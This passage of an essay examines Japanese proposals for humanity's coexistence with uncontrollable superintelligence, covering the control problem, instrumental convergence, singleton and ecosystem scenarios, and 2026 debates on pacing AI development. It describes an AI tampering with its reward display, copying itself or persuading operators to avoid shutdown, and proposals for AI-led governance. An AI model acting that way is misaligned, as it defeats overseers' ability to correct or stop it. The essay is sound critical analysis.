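# Japanese proposals for coexistence with superintelligence that humans cannot control

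## The people, the writings and the basic terms

Since 2015 a small group of Japanese researchers has written about how humanity might survive alongside artificial intelligence (AI) that it cannot control. Most of them work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems its designers never foresaw, much as a person can. They expect AGI to surpass human ability, and they doubt that human control will last once it does. So their proposals mostly concern what a world of many powerful AI agents would then look like, whether those agents could live in peace with one another, and whether they would have any reason to protect people.

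English-language work on the dangers of advanced AI is mostly about how to avoid losing control. Hiroshi Yamakawa opened *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), a one-sentence statement, for signature. Its announcement says that "guardrails" and "alignment" dominate the Western discussion, and that such one-sided measures may stop working as AI grows more general and autonomous. A columnist on NDTV responded to the manifesto with "Well, kumbaya", but granted that Yamakawa recognises the threats.

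The group is unusual in Japan too. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) told a conference forum that Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI and had only a minor presence in alignment research. The non-profit that Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi have led since its early years exists to promote the building of AGI, so the group does not oppose the technology. Yamakawa said the non-profit's official target date for AGI was around 2030 in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks (*Full Transcript*, 2017).

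### The people

Yamakawa wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the texts. According to his short biography on an English-language forum, he took a master's degree in physics and then, in 1992, a doctorate in engineering at the University of Tokyo, and joined Fujitsu Laboratories. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had chosen physics because he could not accept the AI of the 1980s, which described the world in hand-written symbols. He returned to AI because of neural networks, and wrote his thesis on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. In 2014 he founded an AI laboratory at Dwango, a Japanese internet company, and directed it until March 2019. He is now a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo.

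Takahashi came to the subject from biology. He studies computational models of living systems and robots that do science, at Keio University and at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. One of these robots searched on its own for the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. Takahashi also served as an expert on the draft guidelines for AI development that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs issued in 2017.

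Yutaka Matsuo, who co-wrote the paper on handing power to digital life, runs the University of Tokyo laboratory where Yamakawa works. In 2017 he headed the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the field's national academic body. The committee's guidelines for researchers include an odd ninth principle, that future AI should obey the same ethical rules as the researchers.

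Two more co-authors come from outside the AGI field. Yusuke Hayashi studied quantum entanglement around black holes and worked at the Bank of Japan before turning to "symbiotic alignment", the term used in *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile on the site of CCBT, a Tokyo arts centre. Yoshinori Okamoto works at Yuasa and Hara, a law and patent firm. The remaining three co-wrote the 2025 machine ethics paper with Yamakawa: Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University, Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University (which trains teachers), and Ryutaro Ichise of the Institute of Science Tokyo.

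### The organisations

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) began in 2013 as a study group of Yamakawa, Matsuo and Yuuji Ichisugi, a researcher at a national industrial research institute. It became a non-profit in August 2015, as the advertising trade magazine Dentsu-ho reported in *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015). Its method is to connect machine-learning modules that represent brain regions, using the brain's wiring as a rough blueprint. In 2017 Yamakawa expected good results from this because people should find it easier to communicate and share values with an AI built like a brain, and because an open blueprint makes it hard for any one company to own the outcome. Harmony between humans and AI was thus part of the programme from early on, but it depended on the AI's similarity to humans. By 2023 Yamakawa no longer trusted the initial design to secure that harmony,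 since he expected advanced AI to increasingly pursue its own survival whatever goals its makers had given it.

JSAI's special interest group on AGI (SIG-AGI) also dates from 2015. Two of the proposals appeared in its series of technical reports. Yamakawa, who chairs the group, and Ichise did most of the work of setting it up, and Rzepka is its chief secretary. Ben Goertzel, a founder of the international AGI research community, gave the keynote at its opening symposium that September. Most of the group's work is ordinary engineering. Its 32nd meeting, held in March, included talks on spiking neural networks and on practising job interviews with a language model (SIG-AGI 2026).

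The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a younger non-profit chaired by Takahashi, with Yamakawa and Hayashi among its directors. In mid-2024 it had about a hundred active members on its messaging channel and ran webinars and study groups on fairly standard safety topics, such as inspecting a neural network's internals to work out what it has learned. In his slides for the 2024 forum, Takahashi sought to widen the field from the "narrow" task of fitting today's AI to the wishes of its developers and users to the "broad" one of achieving a harmonious society of humans, present AI and future AGI. ALIGN has housed the symbiosis work since 1 January 2026, when it opened an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter chaired by Yamakawa. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026), Yamakawa presents the chapter as the successor to the earlier proposals and invites researchers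 to join.

### The writings

The texts differ a good deal in kind, from a journal article to a paragraph-long vision.

- July 2015: Yamakawa's vision of an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", a short personal statement.
- October 2017: the Future of Life Institute's interview with Yamakawa, which reprints that vision.
- June 2018: Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sorts the possible futures into four. It is a Japanese conference paper, revised for JSAI's journal that November; the English translation of 2023 is a preprint.
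- June 2019: Yamakawa (2019), in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, asks what AI would need in order to keep the peace. This is a peer-reviewed journal article.
- March 2023: Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, propose that humans hand technological power to a society of AI agents. Preprint.
- August 2024: *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, by Yamakawa, asks whether such a society could last. Preprint, with a version on a forum.
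- 2024: Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, outline a research field on human survival after control has failed. SIG-AGI technical report.
- 2025: Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, suggests that advanced AI might, under certain conditions, converge on benevolent values. SIG-AGI technical report.
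- 13 June 2025: the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, a public statement for signature, with a forum post to announce it.
- 4 December 2025: Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, set out how to study ethical norms that arise among AIs and humans. Forum post.
- 27 January 2026: a workshop on machine ethics at the AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, in Singapore. Slavkovik, Yamakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Ethics*, edited the proceedings, which came out in April.
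- 19 March 2026: Okamoto's short talk to SIG-AGI on AI agent societies and the certification of AGI.

Of the main proposals, only the 2019 article passed peer review at an international journal. Preprints and forum posts are published without it. The lack of review does not count against the ideas, several of which are too speculative for an ordinary referee to check, but it means that few outsiders have had to examine them closely before publication. The list also makes the body of work look larger than it is. The 2024 paper on digital life reuses much of the text of the 2023 preprint and its central diagram, with the same 17 problems and solutions. Takahashi cites Yamakawa in describing a future of many interdependent agents. Agreement between two of these papers is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

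Yamakawa's position changed between 2015 and 2024. In the 2015 vision, no human could fully understand the ecosystem of AIs and enhanced people, yet humans could steer its basic direction. In the forum version of the 2024 paper, Yamakawa calls human management of a digital society "fundamentally unfeasible". The Post-Singularity Symbiosis report of the same year addresses the case where nobody can control superintelligence.

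### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* means an AI, or a society of AIs, that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A program that beats every human at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. In a 2017 interview, Yamakawa described how AI could reach superintelligence. Once a human-level AGI exists, it could do the work of an AI researcher, and its owners could run many copies day and night, each improving the next generation. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil had estimated that going from an AI as intelligent as one person to one as intelligent as all of humanity combined would take 16 years. Yamakawa thought that a few days or a few months might be enough, unless something like an electricity shortage interfered. The definition includes societies of AIs because this process could just as well produce many agents as a single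 mind.

The *control problem* is the problem of keeping an AI more capable than its makers within limits that they set. At a government symposium in Tokyo in March 2017, Yamakawa suggested a network kill switch as one way to rein in AI that runs in the cloud. Building such a switch for today's ordinary software is an ordinary engineering task. But an AI that could foresee being shut down might first copy itself to other machines, persuade the operator to leave it alone, or make itself so useful that nobody dared to shut it down. The makers would have to block every such route in advance, including routes they were not clever enough to think of.

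*Alignment* means giving an AI goals and behaviour that fit what humans intend or value. Yamakawa's example is an AI that looks after children. To do the job properly, it has to understand what the child feels, and a list of forbidden actions can't give it that understanding. Yamakawa and Matsuo also describe how alignment can go wrong. In their example, an AI receives its reward by reading a number on a display through a camera, and its designers want it to do the task that makes the number go up. The AI can instead stick a piece of paper with a higher number on the display and get a higher reward without doing the task.

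Another difficulty is whose wishes count, and Takahashi's slides quote two definitions of alignment that differ on this. One, from an international scientific report on AI safety, refers to the values and intentions of the developer. The other refers to "our collective interests". An AI that faithfully serves its owner at everyone else's expense is aligned by the first definition but not the second.

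English-language writers often distinguish alignment from control. An aligned AI would behave well even with nobody watching, while control is meant to work even on an AI with bad goals. The Japanese texts mostly don't make this distinction. Yamakawa and Matsuo call the difficulties humans have in controlling AI "AI alignment problems", and Yamakawa and colleagues later group every approach that keeps AI under human direction into a single "control paradigm". An objection to one method can then look like an objection to all of them, although an off switch that fails against a hostile AI might never be needed with a friendly one.

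*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it well known, and the usual illustration, which Yamakawa and Matsuo borrow, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. To make them, it has to stay switched on. It also needs metal and energy, and more of both is always better because its goal is never complete. It does better if nobody interferes and if it improves its own abilities. An AI with the goal of curing every disease would have the same reasons to survive and gather resources, so a harmless-sounding goal offers little protection. The thesis describes a tendency among sufficiently intelligent agents, but it does not establish how strong that tendency would be in any particular system or whether training could suppress it.

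The thesis is a main reason why Yamakawa and Matsuo expect AI to drift away from the goals humans give it. They also use it to argue that all intelligent life, digital or biological, shares one underlying goal, which they call the "survival of information", and that a shared goal could prevent destructive conflict among the agents that hold power. This second argument needs more support than the first, because two agents that each want to survive have the same kind of goal, yet that goal sets them against each other if there is only enough energy for one.

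## Why the proposals assume that superintelligence cannot be controlled

An AI that wants to survive is a danger only if people cannot overrule it. Yamakawa and his co-authors mostly assume that people can't, and the rest of their programme depends on that assumption. But they write about three situations in which AI might be "uncontrollable", and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other two.

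### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

The most familiar situation is a contest in which overseers want to stop an agent and have the means to do it, but the agent plans better and gets its way. This requires both superior ability and a goal that the overseers don't share.

People can also lose control of AI without any contest, because they have come to depend on the systems they would need to switch off. If AI systems ran a country's payments, hospital rosters and food deliveries, the government could still switch them off, but the shops would be empty within days. Takahashi's ecosystem of interdependent agents would be uncontrollable in this way even if no agent in it were hostile. Interactions between AI systems can also cause problems. In *人工知能として認識されない人工知能の埋め込まれる社会に向けて* (roughly, "Towards a society with embedded AI that nobody recognises as AI"), Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo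 warns to expect trouble even if every developer follows sensible guidelines, because systems that are sound individually may do something unforeseen once they interact.

Even if the AI itself is docile, people may fail to control one another, and so fail to control the development of the technology as a whole. Each company or country might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but build it anyway for fear that someone worse will build it first. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, gave this fear of "less responsible" competitors, along with commercial pressure, as a reason why companies carry on.

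None of these failures implies the others. A treaty could prevent anyone from building an AI that would have outwitted everyone, and people may become unable to do without an AI even if it obeys every order.

### How the assumption hardened

Yamakawa did not initially assume that control would fail. His 2015 vision put society "under the purview of a superintelligence" but left the steering to humans, who also had to ensure that everyone got a proper share of the wealth. He did not explain how people would steer something that they could not fully understand and that could have plans of its own.

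Two years later, in the Future of Life Institute interview, Yamakawa expected the United Nations, governments and companies to control AI "in its entirety", with some AI systems monitoring others. The network kill switch that he suggested that March reflects the same expectation of control. At the time, he thought the greatest risk was the growing number of decision-makers with the power to wipe out humanity. AI systems might join them and increase that risk, but AI might also help people contain other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change.

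Yamakawa (2018), in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances*, argued that people should deliberately give up some control. Yamakawa reasoned that accelerating technology complicates the relations between people and organisations, so social rules must change faster than before to keep society stable. People can make only so many collective decisions, and only so quickly, so Yamakawa concluded that they must delegate the right to decide social rules to AI "within a certain range". The design of the AI's value function, the formula it uses to score possible outcomes, then becomes critically important.

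The 2018 argument is about human slowness, and it depends on the AI staying controllable, since there is little point in designing a value function that the AI will not keep. It also takes the acceleration of technology for granted, although a society that can't keep up could try to slow it down. People can sometimes keep choosing the rules even when decisions must be made quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far too fast, but people choose the threshold beforehand. The argument works better as an account of how people could come to depend on AI. Each decision to delegate may make sense at the time, but after enough of them nobody could take the work back.

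By 2024, loss of control had become the starting point. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) bases a research field on the premise that humans cannot control superintelligence as they wish. In the paper on digital life societies from the same year, Yamakawa points out that a decade of discussion had produced no effective solution and that little time might be left. This is a good reason to worry but a weaker basis for predicting that control will fail, because for most of that decade researchers had no AI systems capable enough to test their ideas on.

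The plan that Yamakawa presented at a meeting on symbiosis goes further by including the end of human control. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, it moves from human-led governance through a collaborative stage to AI-led governance. But in the 2025 report on an alliance for intelligence advancement, Yamakawa still describes AI exceeding human control as a risk that instrumental convergence might bring about.

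### What Post-Singularity Symbiosis takes for granted

The "singularity" in Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS) is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and humans lose control of further progress. Yamakawa divides the field's premise into three prerequisites.

Yamakawa calls one of them "superintelligence arrival realism". He argues that superintelligence beyond human control will very probably emerge, because the technology is becoming more feasible and its development is hard to halt. Later events have made the arrival easier to believe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that the two companies' internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. However, Yamakawa also describes the superintelligence that will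 arrive as uncontrollable, and evidence that it is coming is not evidence that nobody will be able to control it.

"Superintelligence-centred long-termism" is the assumption that "the superintelligence that survives" will be motivated to maintain its software and the hardware that runs it. Yamakawa's stated reason is instrumental convergence. The words "that survives" suggest a second argument, natural selection, in which many AIs come and go and those that maintain themselves remain. But selection favours self-maintenance only if that is what keeps an AI running. At present, companies keep a model running because customers find it useful, so selection favours usefulness to humans, much as it did with wheat and dogs. That would change once AIs could maintain their own power stations and chip factories.

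"Conditional preservation of human values" is more of an aim than a premise. Given the other two premises, Yamakawa wants to find ways for humanity to adapt and survive while keeping its current values "as much as possible". This sets no minimum, so a future in which people lost their freedom but still held their festivals could satisfy it if nothing better were possible.

Even if all these prerequisites hold, it doesn't follow that superintelligence can't be controlled, which is the premise they are meant to spell out. An AI could arrive, want to survive and still obey people, for instance because it depends on them for electricity and obedience is the safest way to stay switched on. The prerequisites don't include a reason why control would fail. Some of Yamakawa's own research topics even assume that people would keep some leverage, since they include developing ways for humans to attack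 a superintelligence.

### Preparing for failure and giving up on control

Yamakawa also hedges the premise. He writes that superintelligence may take more than a hundred years to arrive, that humanity may boldly decide to halt its development, or that someone may find a revolutionary way to control it. In any of these cases, people might never use the results of PSS. He defends the work as "prudent preparation". In their technical report, Yamakawa and colleagues also treat the premise as a possibility, writing that PSS should help "even if we cannot control superintelligence".

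This is an argument for insurance, so it does not depend on control being impossible. Let *p* be the probability that control fails, and *d* the harm that preparation would then prevent. Preparing is worthwhile if *p* × *d* outweighs the resources it requires. Because the survival of humanity is at stake, preparing would be worthwhile even if *p* were as low as 5%, as long as *d* is not close to zero. The weak point is therefore *d*. If a superintelligence would ignore anything that people had done beforehand, preparation would be worthless however likely control was to fail.

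The 2025 paper on machine ethics makes a much stronger claim. Yamakawa and his three co-authors call for the whole field to shift from the control paradigm to symbiosis, and their comparison of the two marks continued control over superintelligence as infeasible. Insurance can't justify this shift, because it should supplement prevention, and moving researchers away from control would itself make *p* larger. The shift makes sense only if work on control is nearly hopeless. Yet they list among the paper's limitations that nobody knows how far superintelligence would have power over humanity, so it is also unclear whether control is infeasible.

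In the paper on digital life societies, Yamakawa rules out human management of such a society but calls control of an AI smarter than humans "not entirely impossible". The two claims are compatible because running a vast society is a different task from restraining an agent. A government, for example, can jail a fraudster even though it cannot manage every transaction in its economy.

### Three charges against the control paradigm

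According to the machine ethics paper, controlling superintelligence is infeasible because control does not scale, cannot follow changing values, and cannot manage many agents at once.

The four authors argue that human supervision can't keep pace with AI that improves exponentially. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. This fails when people can't tell which answer is better. A rater who doesn't understand either of two power station designs will pick the one that sounds more convincing, so training rewards the model for sounding convincing.

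This is the most serious charge. The usual reply is that checking is often easier than doing. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check, and people can also use weaker AI systems that they already trust to check stronger ones. In 2017 Yamakawa himself expected AI to monitor AI. It is an open question how widely this approach applies. It works well for a mathematical proof but badly for a thirty-year economic plan, because nobody can check the plan's result without living through it.

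The charge about values is that makers who fix an AI's values in advance cannot allow for later changes in what people care about. An AI that enforced the moral views of 1826 would be a menace today. But this is a problem only if makers set the values once and for all. They could instead retrain the system, replace it, or build it to follow what people currently want. All of these are easier when the makers have more control, so I don't think the charge is a reason to give control up.

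The authors argue, as Hori does, that nobody can easily control the collective behaviour that emerges when advanced AIs interact. It is true that training one model to behave well doesn't guarantee that a market full of models will behave well. But institutions do restrain groups whose behaviour they can't predict, as financial regulators do with banks. The difficulty of controlling collective behaviour is also just as much a problem for symbiosis, which relies on interaction among AIs to produce ethics that favour humans. The authors offer no guarantee that it will, and they call continuous monitoring and adjustment essential, though this is itself a form of control.

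### Whether control is impossible in principle

Yamakawa names the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as a forerunner of PSS for a 2015 book that is partly about how to confine a superintelligence safely. Yampolskiy has since become the best-known English-language advocate of the view that nobody can fully control one. In one of his arguments, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under complete control stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. A safer car waits for the hard shoulder, and a cleverer one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. In the extreme case, the car decides where the passenger would be best off going, without asking. Each step makes the car more helpful but gives the passenger less control, so Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have full safety and full control together. He also argues that people cannot predict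 exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do.

The best reply to these arguments is that they rule out only perfect control, and developers need much less than that. Passengers would be content with a car that never kills anyone and stops within a minute or so of being asked. Developers can also control a system without predicting exactly what it will do. Nobody can predict a champion chess program's next move, but everyone knows it will be legal because the programmers allowed only legal moves. A superintelligence is harder to restrict this way because it acts in the open world, where nobody has a complete list of the actions to forbid.

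In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues more generally against the fatalistic view that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can look inside, and whether it will hold the model back when something seems wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks could become "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. The objection is fair, because showing that care reduces a risk does not show that enough care is possible.

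Amodei (2026) makes a better point in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yamakawa does not think that doom is inevitable, but a belief that control is infeasible could also fulfil itself if the people best able to work on control accepted it and quit.

### Evidence from late 2026

Recent reports from inside the leading AI companies give the Japanese group's premise more support than it had in 2024. According to Mills, who drew on more than two dozen sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The researcher whose resignation Fortune covered said the field has no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards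 better behaviour.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and they describe the methods of 2026, which may improve. But the problems have already appeared in models that are short of superintelligence. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether.

Companies have meanwhile built stronger means of control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes training without internet access and a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is close to the kill switch Yamakawa suggested in 2017, but it works on machines that OpenAI runs and for models still in research. It would do little about dependence, because switching off a model that millions of businesses rely on is a different kind of decision from stopping a research job.

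OpenAI does not claim to have proved that its models are safe. It wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, before frontier training continues. But its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes them as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

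### Whether anyone can slow development down

The insiders who want to stop training share much of Yamakawa's pessimism about control. If people can't control superintelligence but can avoid building it, they have little reason to plan for life alongside it. So the case for symbiosis depends heavily on the claim that nobody can halt development.

Amodei agrees that AI development cannot be stopped but rejects the claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. Amodei wants a slower pace instead. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger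 model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated what such steps would achieve. Lifland (2026) gives the group's median figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to calculate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

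| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

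The delays are short because research continues during them. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers who are waiting for a new model use the best one already in service, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might add a year or two. The figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

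However, they measure mild steps and give little information about drastic ones. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) welcomes the idea but warns that companies could game the measure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

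Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. One company acting alone can therefore delay development only very briefly before a rival overtakes it, and one country for perhaps a year. A longer delay requires an agreement between rivals. This supports Yamakawa's 2024 statement that development is difficult to halt. The stronger claim that nobody can halt it would also require showing that rivals cannot reach such an agreement.

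## Superintelligence as an ecosystem of many agents

If rivals keep developing AI and stay within months of one another, several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. The Japanese group has long hoped for a world of many AIs, and its later work on peace and symbiosis mostly assumes such a world. Whether a single AI could take it over depends partly on physics and the theory of computation. Takahashi's 2018 paper is the group's main attempt to answer this question.

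### Yamakawa's ecosystem of shared intelligent agents

Yamakawa called his 2015 vision an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" (EcSIA). Its members are "augmented human beings" (people who have extended their abilities with technology) and "various public AIs". In this future, a superintelligence oversees a society that balances everyone's happiness against the survival of humankind.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yamakawa argued that a society with many ways of living, including new combinations of humans and AI, is more likely to survive rapid change, because nobody can know beforehand which ones will cope. He admitted that this comes with a "significant sacrifice", presumably because some of them will fail. Ordinary humans could be among the failures, even if diversity makes it more likely that something survives.

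The vision is also hard to reconcile with Yamakawa's fear of too many decision-makers. In the same interview, he suggested calculating humanity's "half-life" from the number of agents able to destroy it. If 10 million agents have this power, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in any given year, the yearly risk is about 1% and humanity has an even chance of lasting 69 years. With 100 million such agents, the half-life drops to 7 years. Yamakawa warned that people trying to stop such agents would complicate the calculation, but it still shows that an ecosystem of powerful agents needs something to restrain them.

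In EcSIA, that is presumably the job of the superintelligence. But if it can overrule everyone else, the ecosystem is hard to distinguish from a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which requires only "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can fend off threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. So a singleton could have millions of other agents living under it. If humans steered the superintelligence, it would be something like a civil service, but Yamakawa gave no reason why it would accept that role.

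### Takahashi's four scenarios

Takahashi sorts possible futures by whether any agent could gain a decisive strategic advantage and, if so, whether something would stop it. He does not include an overseer.

In the singleton scenario, one agent keeps improving itself until it becomes dominant. In the multipolar scenario, the technology would allow this, but a treaty, politics or rivalry between the agents prevents it. In the ecosystem scenario, technical limits stop any agent from becoming dominant, and the result is a network of AIs that depend on one another. People can't predict the network's overall behaviour, and they can't switch it off for the same reason they can't switch off the internet or the power grid. In the upper-bound scenario, AI never reaches human level and never learns to work without human instructions.

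Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Takahashi's definition is more specific and very demanding, since it requires the agent to have an effective counter to every possible move by its opponents. Colonial powers ruled continents without an answer to every possible revolt, because they only had to win most of the fights that happened. So even if no AI could meet Takahashi's standard, one might still be able to rule the world.

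Takahashi also assumes that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Both assumptions favour a world of many agents before the analysis starts. He does allow that a chance event could give one agent a lead that later becomes permanent.

The multipolar and ecosystem scenarios could look identical to people living in them, since both have many AIs and none is in charge. But in a multipolar world, a treaty may be all that prevents a takeover, so repealing it could be a disaster, whereas in an ecosystem no agent could take over even without one. Takahashi suggests viewing the multipolar scenario as a subcategory of the ecosystem, made up of superintelligences, in which "the only difference" is that an agent might still gain a decisive advantage, though that difference matters most when deciding whether to keep the treaty.

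He adds that whether a multipolar world turns into a singleton may depend on whether designers can limit the agents' tendency to acquire resources. Doing so would rely on the control methods that Yamakawa and colleagues later judged infeasible.

### The six constraints

Takahashi describes two routes to a singleton and six constraints that make one harder to reach. In an "outward" intelligence explosion, an agent takes over most of the world's computing resources. In an "inward" one, an agent repeatedly redesigns its own hardware, so that a small lead grows exponentially.

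| Constraint | Effect if it holds | Effect if AI overcomes it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Upper-bound scenario | Opens the other three scenarios |
| Self-improvement | Human designers set the pace, which favours an ecosystem | Offers another way past the upper bound and opens the way to a singleton |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Ability far above human level requires a lot of energy, which favours an ecosystem | Removes one obstacle to a singleton |
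| Physical infrastructure | Slows an inward explosion | Allows an inward explosion and so a singleton |
| Relative advantage | A large lead in computing gives only a small lead in prediction, which favours an ecosystem | Helps an outward explosion |
| Locality | A widely spread agent reacts slowly, which favours an ecosystem | Helps an outward explosion |

On autonomy, Takahashi argues that no law of physics forbids human-level AI, provided that the mind is what the brain computes. In 2018 the open question was whether anyone could build it at a realistic cost, and events since then have largely answered it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, includes these examples of recent work by AI: translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a computer-checked proof of the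 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the power of quantum computers. People still choose most of the tasks, but it is hard to argue that AI will stay below human level.

Takahashi treats self-improvement as an engineering problem that depends on how modular the AI is. Suppose an AI has ten parts, with ten possible designs for each. If every part affects all the others, finding the best AI means testing ten billion combinations. If a designer can improve each part separately, a hundred tests are enough. Nobody knew in 2018 whether human-level intelligence could be divided up like this, but the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative was working on the assumption that it could. Yamakawa saw it as an advantage of the approach that developers could still break the system down into functional parts. The AI could presumably do the same, so if the group's engineering worked, it would remove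 one of the obstacles to a singleton.

Physical infrastructure limits how fast an agent can improve itself, because inventing better chips means forming and testing hypotheses, and the agent can't speed up the physical processes involved. Simulation doesn't help much with new physics, since computing every detail usually takes longer than running the experiment. Genewein and colleagues agree that this would slow self-improvement. But Takahashi makes an exception for agents whose design is still poorly optimised, and that exception is large. According to Genewein and colleagues, better hardware has increased computing power per dollar by about 1.5 times a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three or more. An AI could therefore improve a great deal on the chips it already has.

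Takahashi applies the same reasoning to augmented humans. They start at human level, so he expects them to remain part of an ecosystem unless they replace the physical elements they think with.

### The energy cost of thinking

Takahashi's energy argument begins with the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to

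1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An arithmetic operation on numbers of *N* bits loses between *N* and *N* log₂ *N* bits, or 10 to 33 bits for *N* = 10. Takahashi compares this minimum with the brain, which by his estimate performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts. His rough figures need some correction.

| Step | Energy, recalculated | Takahashi's rough figure |
|---|---|---|
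| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J | Same |
| One 10-bit operation, at the physical minimum | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| One switch in a modern computer | 10⁻¹⁷ J, about 3,500 times the one-bit limit | 10⁻¹⁷ J, about 10,000 times the limit |
| One calculation in the brain | 10⁻¹⁵ J | Not stated, but follows from his estimate |

The brain therefore uses 10,000 to 35,000 times the physical minimum energy per calculation, while Takahashi's numbers imply only 1,000 times. He concludes that physics allows a device that has the computing power of a brain and uses little energy, but that going far beyond humans on conventional digital computers would take a lot of energy. The corrected figures strengthen the first conclusion, because they imply that a 10-watt device could in principle do the calculations of at least 10,000 brains.

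Conventional computers are far from that limit. An arithmetic circuit contains hundreds of switches, so one operation uses at least about as much energy as it does in the brain. But even at the brain's efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could do the raw calculations of 100 million brains. Nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs, or how much intelligence a given number of them produces, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They suggest that superintelligence would need a lot of energy, but not so much that it's impossible. Takahashi also notes that the limit wouldn't apply to reversible computers, which don't erase information.

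The Landauer limit is the same for every agent, but it would even out their abilities only if the leader got close enough to it to slow down while the others caught up. Today's switches still use thousands of times more energy than the limit.

### Why more computing power may buy only a small lead

Two agents with similar resources and incomplete information compete largely by predicting each other. A prediction is useful only if it looks further ahead than the time it takes for the opponent to react and for the predictor's own signals to arrive. Takahashi argues that an agent with more computing power gains little advantage in prediction, because the computation needed to solve many problems grows exponentially with their size.

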